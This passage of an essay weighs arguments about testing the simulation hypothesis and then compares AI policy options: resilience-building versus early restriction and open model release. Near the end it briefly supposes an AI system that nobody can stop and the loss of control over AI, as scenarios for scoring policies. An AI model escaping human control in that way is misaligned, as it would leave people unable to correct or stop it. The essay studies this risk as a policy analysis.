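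Greene adds the premise that scientists should not run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. He says that if physicists had found even a 0.001 percent chance that the Large Hadron Collider would do so, they would have needed extraordinary benefits to justify continuing. The physicist in the earlier example had a 10 percent credence in the simulation hypothesis and thought that 5 percent of simulations would show a cubic pattern. If one in ten of the simulators responsible would end the simulation once the pattern was discovered, her experiment has a 0.05 percent chance of ending the world, which is 50 times Greene's figure.

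The blog post *Don't Fear The Simulators* replies that simulators able to notice the discovery could also prevent it by making the detector report the wrong result. They would have years of warning, because physicists publish their plans, and they would probably have seen many earlier civilizations try the same test. Greene argues that simulators could not interfere much without spoiling their data. That is a reasonable point about changing people's minds or the laws of physics. But a faked detector reading would give the simulated physicists the result that unsimulated physicists would have got, and so keep the simulation closer to real history.

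Hanson's essay gives another reason for doubt. Real history probably includes many people who suspected that they were simulated, so a faithful simulation should include them too. Simulators might lose interest in a world where too few people raised the question. They might also want to see what happens when a civilization discovers the truth, particularly if they suspect that they are simulated themselves. In that case, they might end simulations in which nobody looks for it.

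Greene considers the charge that his argument is a version of Pascal's wager, in which one should believe in God because the reward would be infinite. A standard objection to the wager is that a different god might punish those who believe for that reason. Greene replies that this objection is powerful only against infinite rewards. His argument uses large but finite losses, so it depends on which possibility is more likely. He is right, but he therefore needs evidence that simulators are more likely to punish testing than to punish a failure to test. He relies on how people use simulations now, which is weak evidence about beings who can simulate a world. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule doesn't help either. If your range of probabilities allows for both kinds of simulator, testing and not testing could each end the world, and the rule favours the option with the lower maximum probability of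 doing so.

Greene has a better argument against *creating* simulations. He imagines a computer scientist called Margaret who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past. The program deletes any simulated Margaret who decides to run it. Margaret cannot tell whether she is the original or a simulation. Running the program is worth 1 to her if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0 either way.

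If the original Margaret runs a million simulations and all the copies reason as she does, a Margaret who decides to run the program is almost certainly a copy about to be deleted. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what you would expect on learning that you had done it, gives running the program a value of

1/1,000,001 − 1,000,000/1,000,001 = about −0.999998

so she should not run it. Causal decision theory considers only what her action would bring about, and gives no stable answer. The more confident she is that she won't run the program, the more confident she can be that she is the original and that running it is safe. But as she becomes inclined to run it, she should increasingly suspect that she is a copy.

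Greene concludes that Margaret should not write the program, and that if she expects to refrain, she can infer that she is probably not simulated. He thinks humanity should reason the same way about ancestor-simulations. The argument is convincing for Margaret because she wrote the rules and every copy of her faces the same choice. But we do not know whether simulated people usually get as far as building simulations. As Thomas argued, finding simulations raises the odds of being in one only if simulated people are more likely than unsimulated people to find them.

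### Resilience or early precaution

Faced with uncertainty about AI, some people want society to prepare for many kinds of harm, while others would rather governments restrict dangerous systems before the harm is clear.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by people and organisations. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They support a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected of them.

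Kapoor and Narayanan gave the detailed case in May, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. For years, programs that anyone could download have been better than people at finding software flaws. Attackers benefited, but defenders used the same tools to repair their systems. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whether or not a terrorist used AI. Restrictions, by contrast, depend on a single barrier. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so keeping dangerous abilities out of reach for longer would require governments to control more and more research. A cheaper way to train models could then defeat the effort.

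They acknowledge that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. They also explain that governments have done little to build resilience because it needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

The claim that resilience is neglected needs some qualification, because Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. That commitment does not guarantee protection, however. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe.

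People who favour acting early emphasise the risks of delay. *Radical Optionality* argues that waiting carries its own risks, even though deep uncertainty makes it tempting. The legal research organisation LawAI makes a related case for keeping governments' options open. It assumes there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that a technology with so much military importance will need some government oversight. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* applies the point to Amodei's proposal to require transparency first and use the evidence to write stricter rules later. If powerful AI is one or two years away, as he believes, the stricter rules may come too late. The plan to wait for a warning failed under the same condition in the robust decision making example.

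Much of the disagreement depends on two scores for the dangerous future in the table at the start of this section. Resilience scores −50 because it limits the damage. If the danger is an AI system that nobody can stop, resilience might achieve nothing and score −120, the same as waiting. Minimax regret would then select restriction. But restriction scores 0 only because it works. If it only delayed the danger by a few months and scored −100, both minimax regret and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would select resilience. A person who mainly fears cyberattacks and a person who mainly fears losing control of AI can therefore use the same rule and reach opposite conclusions.

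People who disagree about the probabilities can still agree on many policies. The 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists "no regret" policies that should help in any future, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. The name is slightly exaggerated, since money spent on these policies can't be spent on anything else. A law whose restrictions take effect only after an agreed warning could also belong on the list, if the warning is likely to come early enough.

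Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download. They admit this conflict and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice works for subsidies and regulations, which governments can withdraw, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. The decision to release the most capable models therefore has to be right the first time.
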